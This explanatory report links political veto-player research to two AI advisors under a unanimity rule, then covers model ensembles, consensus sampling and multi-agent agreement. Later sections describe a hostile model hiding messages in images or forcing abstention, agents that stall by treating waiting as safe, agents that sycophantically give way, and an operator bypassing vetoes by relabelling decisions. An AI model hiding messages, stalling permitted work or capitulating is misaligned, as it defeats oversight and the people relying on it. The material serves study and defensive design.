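David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) was the first book to test systematically whether divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress, produces fewer important laws. Mayhew identified the landmark laws of 1946 to 1990 using first judgements from the time and then policy specialists' later assessments. He found that unified government did not produce significantly more landmark laws, as Binder recounts in *Polarized We Govern?* (2014).

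This seems to conflict with veto-player theory, since divided government gives a rival party a veto. Krehbiel's model could reconcile the two, because the filibuster usually gives the minority party a veto even under unified government.

The null result is also less firm than it first appeared, because it depends partly on which laws count as important. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones, 2001) reports that Kelly re-examined Mayhew's data with different criteria for significance and found that divided government did reduce the number of significant laws. Cameron and colleagues found fewer landmark laws under divided government but more laws of lesser significance.

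Binder responded by measuring output against the agenda. She took the issues from unsigned editorials in the *New York Times* and called an issue salient if the paper devoted at least four editorials to it during a two-year Congress. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to check whether Congress and the president had acted on it. The gridlock score is the share of issues on which they had not acted. Editorial writers can call for action without a bill or any prospect of one, so this method catches some proposals that an expected veto would keep off the floor. It can't catch them all, because editorial writers may also give up on hopeless causes, and one newspaper's priorities are not the whole country's.

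The 2011–12 Congress left 71% of salient issues unresolved, roughly tying 1999–2000 for the worst score since the series began in 1947. (Brookings, the think tank where Binder worked, gave the figure as 75% in its summary of the paper.) Deadlock trended upward over the whole period. Even unified government left an average of 40% of issues unresolved.

The score probably understates some failures. In 2012, Congress renewed the federal highway programme for two years instead of the usual six because the parties could not agree on how to pay for it, and Binder counted this as a success. The score can also count one long deadlock, such as that over immigration, as several failures, because unresolved issues tend to return in the next Congress.

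The Congress of 2001–02 shows how quickly deadlock can disappear when nobody wants the status quo. It left 12 of its 35 salient issues (34%) unresolved. Eight of the 35 arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress acted on all eight, so the 12 failures were among the other 27 issues (44%). The same people held the same vetoes over both groups of issues. For the eight, the status quo had moved outside the range that any of them would defend, just as a reservoir target of 90% is outside the range that either advisor would defend.

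In Binder's statistical model, polarisation between the parties and differences in views between the House and Senate explain much of the remaining variation, and both go with more deadlock. Binder (1999) had already argued in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* that conflict within Congress may matter more than conflict between Congress and the president. In the longer series, divided government still goes with more deadlock, but the effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of the weakness comes from 2003–04, when Republicans controlled both branches and 60% of the issues went unresolved. The effect is significant without that Congress, but a result that depends on leaving out one of only 33 Congresses is fragile.

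The evidence on distance is more persuasive. Deadlock rose from 34% in 2001–02 to 71% in 2011–12, although the constitution gave vetoes to the same institutions throughout. The number of vetoes alone therefore can't explain the increase.

Krehbiel's gridlock interval had little support until *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* separated the ideological laws on Mayhew's list from the rest. A wider interval was then associated with fewer ideological laws, but it did not predict the number of other laws.

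Dividing the data after earlier tests have disappointed gives researchers another chance to find support for a theory, which calls for some caution. But the division follows from the theory itself, because the interval runs along a line from left to right and applies only to questions that divide legislators that way. The reservoir's core has the same limit. The operator can use it to predict that the advisors will block any change to a 60% target, but not whether they would approve replacing a broken gauge.

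### Coalition governments in Europe

A party in a coalition government can usually block a law by threatening to leave, so each governing party is roughly a veto player. Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) tested whether coalitions of parties with distant views pass fewer significant laws, using 75 laws on working time and conditions from 15 Western European countries over about ten years. Coalitions whose parties were further apart ideologically did pass fewer laws, but 75 laws is only about one per country every two years.

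*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) reports that later tests gave mixed results. In a study of labour reforms in 20 democracies, Becher found that veto players constrained ministers. Conley and Bekafigo found that ideological distance had only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland, and Boockmann found that it had no effect on whether 17 countries ratified international labour conventions.

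Angelova and colleagues then assembled a much larger set of about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms from 13 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. They coded the reforms by hand from more than 1,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports and cross-checked them against OECD surveys. For all governments taken together, the distance between the governing parties did not have the predicted effect.

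The prediction did hold for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. These cabinets need the consent of every governing party to pass a law, and that consent is enough. An oversized coalition can pass a law without at least one of its parties. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so a researcher who counts only governing parties will miss some of the real veto players. Curini and Zucchini improved the theory's predictions for minority governments by counting the opposition parties that supported the cabinet.

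This support from one subgroup is stronger evidence than such a finding usually is after a general test fails, because the theory's assumptions fit this subgroup best and Tsebelis's smaller study had shown the same pattern, with a statistically significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets. Two AI advisors under a unanimity rule meet those assumptions exactly, since the program takes an action if and only if both approve.

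Angelova and colleagues also found more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when a government's position was further from existing policy. Both results fit the idea that a bad or distant status quo makes agreement easier. They also suggest that vetoes don't explain every period with few reforms, because a government that already has the policies it wants will pass few reforms even if nobody can stop it.

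### The European Union under unanimity

The European Union is the closest thing to a large-scale test of unanimity itself. Its 27 governments adopt about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. But they must agree unanimously on foreign policy, defence, the admission of new members, treaty changes and parts of the budget.

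Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, has counted 48 EU vetoes since mid-2011, according to *Is the EU's own veto right a leverage tool?* (Heinz, 2026). Hungary cast 21 of them, or 44%, and Poland cast seven. The total averages about three a year for the whole Union. Hungary's vetoes had also become more frequent. By March 2025 it had cast 18, nine of them since October 2023 (Ovádek, 2025).

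The count of three vetoes a year doesn't show what share of decisions governments block, because it leaves out how many they could have vetoed. It also covers only the vetoes that governments cast, which Ovádek calls the peak of the iceberg. A threatened veto can make the other governments change a proposal or pay compensation, and the decision then passes without appearing in the count.

Governments also use vetoes to win concessions unrelated to the decision. *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas) reports that they usually aimed to gain ground in disputes over the rule of law or frozen EU funds. In early 2026, Hungary blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine over a separate dispute about the Druzhba oil pipeline (Nuttall, 2026, *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes*). Under veto-player theory, which leaves out such bargains, each veto would be a sign that the proposal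 made the blocking country worse off. But some of the 48 vetoes were probably signs that the proposal mattered a great deal to the other countries.

The many decisions that pass are just as hard to explain with a simple model of independent votes. *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (Fiott and Tercovich, 2023) examines the eight packages of sanctions on Russia that EU governments agreed unanimously between February and October 2022. If each of the 27 governments had independently had a 95% chance of approving each package, a single package would have passed 25% of the time, and all eight would have passed about once in 65,000 attempts.

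The governments had strong common reasons to act after the invasion, and they could negotiate each package before approving it, so they were not voting independently on finished proposals. The formula pⁿ for unanimous approval by n independent advisors therefore badly underestimates how often a negotiating body will agree. It may still be a fair guide for AI models that answer yes or no to a fixed proposal.

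Fiott and Tercovich found different results in other cases. In 2021, one government blocked a statement on human rights in Hong Kong, although existing restrictions on exports of security equipment continued. A disagreement over whether to impose parallel sanctions on Turkey delayed the 2020 sanctions on Belarus but didn't prevent them. In the Russian case, Fiott and Tercovich judge that unanimity made the EU's position more credible, as long as nobody used the veto. Their comparisons with majority voting are hypothetical, so they can't show what would have happened under that rule. Fiott and Tercovich conclude that neither rule is best in every case.

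Some vetoes also give way under pressure. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) observes that Hungary repeatedly withdrew vetoes when key governments pushed back hard. In December 2023, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room, and the other leaders agreed to open accession negotiations with Ukraine.

### Getting around a veto

The EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets shows that the effect of a veto depends on the default. *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* (Gros, 2025) reports that the freeze used to need unanimous renewal every six months. Unanimity therefore favoured releasing the money, because a single government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. In December 2025, the EU made the freeze indefinite, so the assets now stay frozen if nobody acts. It did this under Article 122, a treaty clause that permits decisions by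 qualified majority in severe economic difficulties or exceptional circumstances.

Accounts differ on whether this defeated a veto. Kiorri, in *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, describes Article 122 as a way of sidelining Hungary's objections, while Gros writes that Hungary and its partners chose not to object. Critics argue that Article 122 sets no clear threshold for an emergency, which leaves it open to abuse. The EU's Court of Justice could annul decisions that rest on it, though nobody has yet won such a case.

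At a meeting in December 2025, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic let the Ukraine loan go forward in return for not having to help pay the interest. Gros estimates that this saved them about €80 million a year together, less than 1% of the roughly €9 billion they received net from the EU budget. Gros predicted that December 2025 might mark the beginning of the end of unanimity in foreign policy, but this soon looked premature because Hungary blocked the loan despite the agreement.

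*Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes how Hungary, under a new government in 2026, dropped its veto on Ukraine's accession talks in a compromise that recognised its concerns about the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. The governments planned to open the first of six clusters, or groups of policy areas, on 15 June. In October, *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (Euronews, 2026) reported further progress, and on 20 November Euronews (2026) reported that Hungary was giving up its veto on the remaining questions.

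The other governments had spent years looking for ways around Hungary's veto, but a change in one veto holder's goals did more to reduce deadlock than any of them, even though the unanimity rule stayed the same. The new government also got something in return, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the change in goals. Still, it fits the theory's claim that the distance between veto players' goals matters as well as the rule.

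It did not end vetoes in general. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) reports that Slovakia partly took over Hungary's role on Russia, and that Germany blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians. In the reservoir case, if the most extreme of several advisors moves toward the others, the next most extreme one sets the edge of the core. On a different issue, a different one may be the most extreme.

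In September 2026, eleven governments, including France and Germany, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to explore more majority voting. Nuttall reports that they also wanted any government that blocks a decision to give well-founded reasons and to stop linking its veto to unrelated disputes. None of the Baltic states signed. Verfassungsblog argues that large countries can usually insist on their vetoes while small ones are pressured to agree, contrary to small countries' traditional view that unanimity protects them against large ones.

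The unanimity rule is difficult to replace because, as Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin told Heinz and Batista Cabanas, "you can only get rid of unanimity with unanimity". The treaties contain passerelle clauses, which let governments switch to majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision. Kiorri writes that nobody has used one since they were introduced in 2009.

Accession talks may be easier to reform. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* points out that the treaties don't require unanimity at the intermediate steps, where it is required only by each candidate's negotiating framework. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed qualified majority voting for opening and closing negotiating chapters, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Proposes Qualified Majority for Cluster Talks* (2026). The Commission also wants future accession treaties to allow the suspension of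 a new member's voting rights in the most serious cases of backsliding, as The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports. This would limit a country's veto before it joins, which is much easier than removing the veto afterward.

### A Polish parliament and five central banks

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth had a harsher veto than the EU's. A single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament, and cancel everything that session had passed. Deputies used this *liberum veto* from the middle of the seventeenth century until the reforms of the late eighteenth. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, and only one passed any under Augustus III, who reigned for the last thirty years of that period. Russia and Prussia could keep the country weak cheaply because they had to bribe only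 one deputy.

Much of the damage came from tying all of a session's laws together. Suppose a session considers 20 measures and each has a 3% chance of provoking an objection, independently of the rest. If an objection blocks only the measure concerned, 97% of the measures pass on average, but if it cancels the whole session, all 20 fail 46% of the time. A combined proposal can help two opposed advisors agree when each gains from part of it, as with the reservoir's target and refill date, but combining unrelated decisions means that one objection blocks them all.

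Central bank committees can act as if they need consensus even without a formal veto. In *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010), Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia compared four models of how committees set interest rates. In one the median member decides, in two the chairman has special power, and in the consensus model a change needs more than a simple majority. They fitted the models to decisions by the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Swedish Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best at all five, even though some of them formally decide by simple majority.

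The consensus model also has a gridlock interval, within which the interest rate does not change. Central banks still change rates because economic news moves all the members' preferred rates in the same direction and eventually leaves the current rate outside the interval. The interval is narrow because the members broadly share a goal. Two reservoir advisors with ideals of 40% and 80% would need a much larger shift. If a forecast moved both ideals by the same amount, it would have to move them by more than 20 points before the advisors could agree to change a target of 60%.

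The consensus model fit better than the other three, but that doesn't prove committees really work by consensus. Still, the study suggests that a written voting rule is an unreliable guide to how much agreement a group requires in practice.

### What carries over to AI advisors

Elections make politicians block proposals they might otherwise accept. Binder cites Frances Lee's finding that margins of party control in Congress since 1980 have been about half what they were between 1933 and 1980. When each party expects to win full control soon, it has little reason to settle for half of what it wants. Nguyen notes that EU governments often threaten vetoes shortly before national elections to show voters that they are standing up to Brussels. Two AI advisors have no voters and gain nothing from an operator's failure, unless their training rewards them for beating each other. They would therefore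 probably deadlock less often than legislatures do.

However, elections also end deadlocks by replacing veto players. Hungary's vetoes on Ukraine's accession talks lasted until voters changed the government. Tsebelis likewise expected a government to pass a larger number of significant laws the more its views differed from its predecessor's. Elections don't replace a flood advisor with a fixed priority. If its ideal target and the supply advisor's don't change, a target of 60% could last as long as the two models do, so the operator would have to review the advisors' priorities from time to time to make change possible.

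Career concerns similarly discourage vetoes. A minister who blocks a colleague's proposal may need that colleague's support next month, and a government that vetoes too often can become isolated. These pressures probably explain some of the agreement in councils, and a model that judges one proposal at a time faces no comparable pressure.

Without side payments, such as money or favours, a supply advisor can't hold up an urgent flood release to extract a concession on something else. But nobody can use such payments to win its consent to a change that would harm its interests slightly and benefit the operator a lot. The EU often gets past a veto by granting opt-outs or releasing funds. An operator who wanted the same flexibility would have to include the compensation in the proposal.

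Governments that bargain in public hide their motives, because admitting that they were using a veto as leverage would weaken their position. Patrick Müller, a professor at the University of Vienna, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary tried to hide such use of its veto. An operator can test a model's stated reason for blocking a proposal by changing one part of the proposal at a time and seeing when the verdict changes. A council cannot test a government's reason this way, because it cannot rerun a summit with a different pipeline dispute.

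Workarounds for vetoes carry over to AI advisors more easily than the motives behind vetoes do. The EU avoided one kind of veto by moving a decision to a legal basis that required only a majority. A dam operator could do much the same by calling a lower target "maintenance" if maintenance didn't need the advisors' approval. The log would then show few vetoes and little deadlock, even though the flood and supply advisors no longer controlled the water level. Anyone assessing such a system from its records also needs a list of the decisions that never reached the advisors.

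## What do machine-learning systems do when their models disagree?

Engineers combine machine-learning models into groups called ensembles. The models in an ensemble usually share a task, such as forecasting tomorrow's inflow to a reservoir, and disagree because some of them are wrong, whereas governments on a council usually disagree because they want different things. An engineer can average the models' outputs, treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, or have the system refuse to answer. Refusal is the closest of these to a mutual veto, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly how many questions it leaves unanswered.

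### Averaging, and reading the spread

Suppose three models forecast that a storm will raise the reservoir by 2, 3 and 7 percentage points. Their average is 4, and if some forecasts are too high and others too low, part of the error cancels. Because of the wide spread, an operator should trust this average less than if the forecasts had been 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. When the models predict categories instead of numbers, a majority vote replaces the average, and the size of the majority replaces the spread.

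Combining models' answers helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 57% of the time, while the most common of the 12 answers was right 37% of the time. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote did not always select it because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

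Agreement is also an unreliable measure of confidence. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 people drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Answers that agreed more were correct more often, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model's answers agreed most, but the extra agreement brought no gain in accuracy. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of its answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. These models are now old, and the test mostly compared each model with itself.

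### The price of refusing

A system that can decline to answer needs two scores. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions about flooding and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 2%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies these definitions to modern networks and plots risk against coverage, since a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer cases.

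A model's coverage or accuracy can mislead when considered alone. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) tested whether models could fill in official crash records from police narratives. The model with the highest coverage filled in only 43.2% of the values, and models that answered less often matched the official record better on the values they did fill in. The models were almost unanimous on lighting and road surface because they left those fields blank.

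### Answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the strictest case, a system that must never give a wrong answer. Their system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only when all of them agree.

Suppose a town below the dam floods whenever the release exceeds some fixed but unknown rate. Past records show that 300 cubic metres per second was safe and that 500 caused a flood. Every threshold between the two fits the records, so the rule outputs "safe" up to 300 and "flood" from 500 upward, and gives no output in between. If the questions are spread evenly over releases from 0 to 1,000, its coverage is 80%. A new record of a safe release at 400 would narrow the gap and raise coverage to 90%.

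The rule makes no errors because the true threshold is always among the ones it keeps. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other error-free rule can answer more cases. At a release of 450, one surviving threshold implies a flood and another doesn't, and either could be correct, so any answer risks a mistake. The best possible coverage is therefore one minus the probability that the surviving hypotheses disagree on a case, as *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states.

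With N hypotheses to start from and m examples, coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 hypotheses and δ = 5%, a thousand examples guarantee about 93% coverage and a hundred guarantee only 28%. With 72 or fewer, the formula guarantees nothing.

With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, two groups of points lie on arcs that bulge toward each other, and each hypothesis is a straight line between the groups. A new point on an arc always sticks out slightly beyond the straight segment joining its neighbours, so some line fits all the old points but puts the new one on the wrong side. The rule therefore refuses every new case, however many examples it has seen. This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage grows with the data when points are drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped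 clusters.

In practice, an ensemble can end up answering almost nothing. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tests an ensemble with a rule that sets its own standard for when to answer. On one set of trivia questions, the ensemble answered only 1–6%, and 94–100% of those answers were correct.

The guarantee of no errors holds only if the data are clean and the starting list includes a true hypothesis. If a clerk had recorded a flood at 250 that a tributary had actually caused, and the only safe release on record was 200, the rule would predict a flood at 280 instead of abstaining, even if 280 was safe. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption of a perfect hypothesis and aimed instead to match the best one available. The exact method is hard to compute.

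This rule and the reservoir's unanimity rule treat a shared "no" differently. Here, if every hypothesis predicts a flood, the system answers "flood", and it refuses to answer only when the hypotheses disagree. Under the reservoir's rule, a new target is blocked whether one advisor objects or both do. An operator who records both votes can still tell whether both advisors blocked a proposal or only one did.

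### Consensus sampling

Two models that generate long texts or pictures almost never produce exactly the same output, so a system can't wait for them to agree. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare the probabilities that the models assign to an output. They worry about dangers that no inspection of the output could reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. They reason that an output is safer if several models could well have produced it.

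The procedure takes k models, a number s of them to treat as safe (without knowing which), and a limit of R tries:

1. Pick a model at random and draw a candidate output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again with a new candidate. After R rejections, abstain.

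With two models and s = 1, the chance of acceptance is the lower probability divided by the average of the two. Suppose two models each write a plan for a storm, and only four plans are possible:

| Plan | Model A | Model B | Chance of being drawn | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 50% | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Release slowly | 30% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Release fast | 20% | 10% | 15% | 67% |
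| Divert into a canal | 0% | 70% | 35% | 0% |

Model B assigns the canal plan a high probability, but the plan can never be accepted because model A assigns it zero probability. Either model can rule out a plan this way, while a low but nonzero probability only makes acceptance unlikely.

The overlap Z is the sum of the lower figures in each row, here 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. It is also the chance that a single try produces an output, so the chance of abstaining is

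(1 − Z)^R

With five tries that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the overlap were 0.05, it would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output over R tries is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This is because the chance in any one try is at most those models' average chance of producing an unsafe output themselves. The bound holds for every possible set of bad outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

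The bound is only useful when the safe models are very safe. Suppose the fast release is the dangerous plan. Model B alone would choose it 10% of the time, and the bound for five tries is 50%. The actual risk is about 28%, which is higher than with model B alone. If the safest model's risk were one in a million, the bound would be five in a million, which most operators would accept.

With s = 1 the safety bound always holds, but Kalai and colleagues note that an adversary can force abstention. If a hostile model B puts all its probability on plans that model A never writes, the overlap is zero and the system never answers. Setting s = 2 doesn't help when there are only two models, because the procedure then accepts every candidate, including the hostile ones. Adding a third model helps if two of the three are safe and overlap by at least 0.2. The third then cannot push the probability of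 abstention above 0.9^R after R tries, which is 59% for five tries and 12% for 20.

Honest models can cause the same trouble. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which language models' outputs overlapped very little even though developers had trained the models in the same way. In a long text, small differences, such as in punctuation, can multiply until almost no output is likely under both models. Overlap is much easier to achieve with short answers, and for a yes-or-no decision it just means that the models agree.

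In a small test with images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one try to zero with four. The hostile source was easy to catch because it gave probability one to its own picture and zero to everything else.

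### Removing the option to abstain

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. This version stores rejected candidates. After R failures, it takes those that came closest to acceptance and returns the one to which the most favourable models give the highest probability.

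In exchange, it assumes that unsafe models are a minority. In a group of two, that means both must be safe, so the guarantee disappears when one is unsafe, which is when the other's veto would matter. The risk bound also gains a term, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. This term becomes negligible as the number of tries, R, grows, but with an overlap, Z, of 0.05 and five tries, the system would use the fallback 77% of the time. If the fallback were unsafe in a fifth of those cases, it would add about 15 percentage points of risk. A hundred tries would nearly eliminate that added risk but make the other part of the bound 20 times larger.

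In tests where simulated unsafe models were in the minority, safe models produced 83% of the new method's final outputs, against 20% for consensus sampling. This measure counts abstentions against consensus sampling, which abstained in 72% of runs. Only about 8% of consensus sampling's runs ended with an output from an unsafe model, compared with 17% for the new method. Removing abstention therefore produced many more answers, but also about twice as many bad ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens by default when the system doesn't answer.

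### How often do different models make the same mistake?

All of these methods miss an error that every model makes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often hundreds of models shared errors on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem.

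Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. An operator who asks two language models about next week's storm is therefore unlikely to get independent views.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, the number is

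k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two such judges are equivalent to about 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99%.

A large panel can do even worse than its pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. Two advisors are a simpler case, because their individual error rates and the correlation between their errors determine how often both are wrong.

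Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the two-model case by having pairs of models judge whether claims were true. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The usual remedy is to choose models from different families. This lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

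Liu's results are more encouraging, at least for mathematics. All four of Liu's models gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of problems in one mathematics benchmark, but on 14.3% of questions in a multiple-choice test with ten options. A hard calculation can go wrong in many ways, so mistaken models usually give different answers. But a decision to approve or block a proposal has only one wrong answer, so whenever two advisors both err, they agree.

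Some shared errors can still be caught without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present a claim and its opposite separately to both models, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) try counter-evidence instead. They sampled one model eight times on medical exam questions, and 100 of the 746 unanimous first-round answers were wrong. Every one of those 746 votes was 8–0, so the vote count couldn't be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. When the researchers then showed the model documents with evidence against its answer, it changed 14–27% of the wrong answers and only 3–6% of the right ones. An operator could run the same test after both advisors approve an action, although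 most of the wrong answers in this study did not change.

### Uncertainty and conflict

The models in an ensemble all predict the same thing, so when they disagree, the most likely explanation is that the case is hard. The flood advisor and the supply advisor may instead disagree because they have different goals. With the target at 60%, they will disagree about raising it to 70% even if both have an exact forecast of next month's rainfall. A system that treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty will request another forecast, and both advisors will vote the same way again.

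Consensus sampling doesn't make this distinction either. It uses the probability that each model produces an output, which doesn't measure whether the model's priority gains from that output. Suppose each advisor generated target levels in a bell curve around its ideal, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two curves would overlap by about 0.05, so with five tries the system would abstain about 79% of the time. When it did answer, nearly three quarters of its answers would lie between 55% and 65%. If the current target were 79%, the supply advisor would veto all of these apparent compromises in an ordinary vote.

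An operator who wants to know whether the advisors disagree because the facts are uncertain or because their goals conflict could replace each advisor with a small ensemble of models that share its priority. If the flood models disagree among themselves, the facts are probably uncertain and a better forecast may help. If every flood model blocks a proposal and every supply model approves it, the goals probably conflict.

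Opposed priorities don't protect against shared factual errors. Suppose the target is 90% and the operator proposes releasing water quickly to lower the level to 80%. The lower level fits both advisors' priorities. If they run on the same language model and both wrongly predict that the downstream channel can carry the flow, both will approve the release and the town will flood.

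## Do AI agents told to agree stall, give way or settle?

Unlike the models in an ensemble, language models can discuss a case, so a designer worried about deadlock might let the flood and supply advisors exchange messages before they vote. Suppose the target is 90%, so both would gain from a level between 70% and 90%. They might argue until time runs out, which leaves the target at 90%. The supply advisor might give way and approve 62%, which is worse for supply than no change. Or they might settle on 76%.

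If the target is 60%, no other level suits both advisors, so the correct result is no agreement. If they do agree, one of them has given way. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether there was a proposal both could accept. Most experiments on agreement between language models avoid this problem by giving all the agents the same goal.

### Stalling with nothing at stake

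In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent the others a number and a justification. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. In 600 runs without hostile agents, the group reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time, and most failures were timeouts.

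Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Both are small models, so these rates are a poor guide to what stronger ones would do. When the instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, although none were, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%. Telling each advisor to be wary of the other could cause similar delays. Groups of four did better than groups of 16, and the experiment included no pairs. A valid agreement required every agent to hold the same number, so a game counted as a failure if two thirds of the agents stopped it while the rest still disagreed.

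Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on an even smaller Llama model. Without hostile agents, 60% to 90% of runs ended in agreement, though each batch had only ten runs. When a simple program removed the highest and lowest numbers before the agents saw them, nearly every run ended in agreement. Two advisors can't use this method, because removing the higher and lower of two numbers leaves nothing.

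Stalling can also come from a habit of waiting. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. When the agents took turns, players that moved at random never deadlocked in 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of 20 runs because its agents waited too often. When everyone moved at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs. One round of messages before each move barely helped, but three rounds eliminated the deadlocks, and so did a rule about which fork to pick up first. Although these agents were competing for forks rather than voting on a proposal, a veto makes waiting easy, and an advisor that treats waiting as the safe choice will keep the default in force even when both advisors would gain from a change.

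Agents with a shared goal can sometimes agree without discussion. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated robots that had chosen the same destination. Each robot used its own copy of a language model to decide which of them should go there. With five of the seven models, the copies gave the same answer in more than 90% of conflicts at the first attempt. If a second attempt also failed, a random draw decided. This worked because the robots shared the goal of finishing the team's work quickly and had the same table of distances, so each copy could work out the same best answer. The flood and supply advisors would reach different answers from the same facts, and a random draw would override one of them.

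More discussion can't end a deadlock if no option would satisfy everyone. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) uses this to waste the computing budgets of scammers' AI systems, by asking for a committee of three roles whose standards no compromise can meet. At a target of 60%, the reservoir's advisors also have standards that no compromise can meet.

### Giving way

An operator can easily see that a discussion has timed out, but will find it harder to notice that an advisor has given way, because the record then shows an agreement.

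In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between agents, which they define as agreeing too much with another agent at the expense of the assigned job. Their agents answered questions, read each other's answers and revised their own. Among debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right, the researchers measured the share that ended with at least one agent wrong. With two agents, this share was 55–63% on a hard exam and 80–86% on a test of common sense. With three agents, it was 27–37% and 43–52%.

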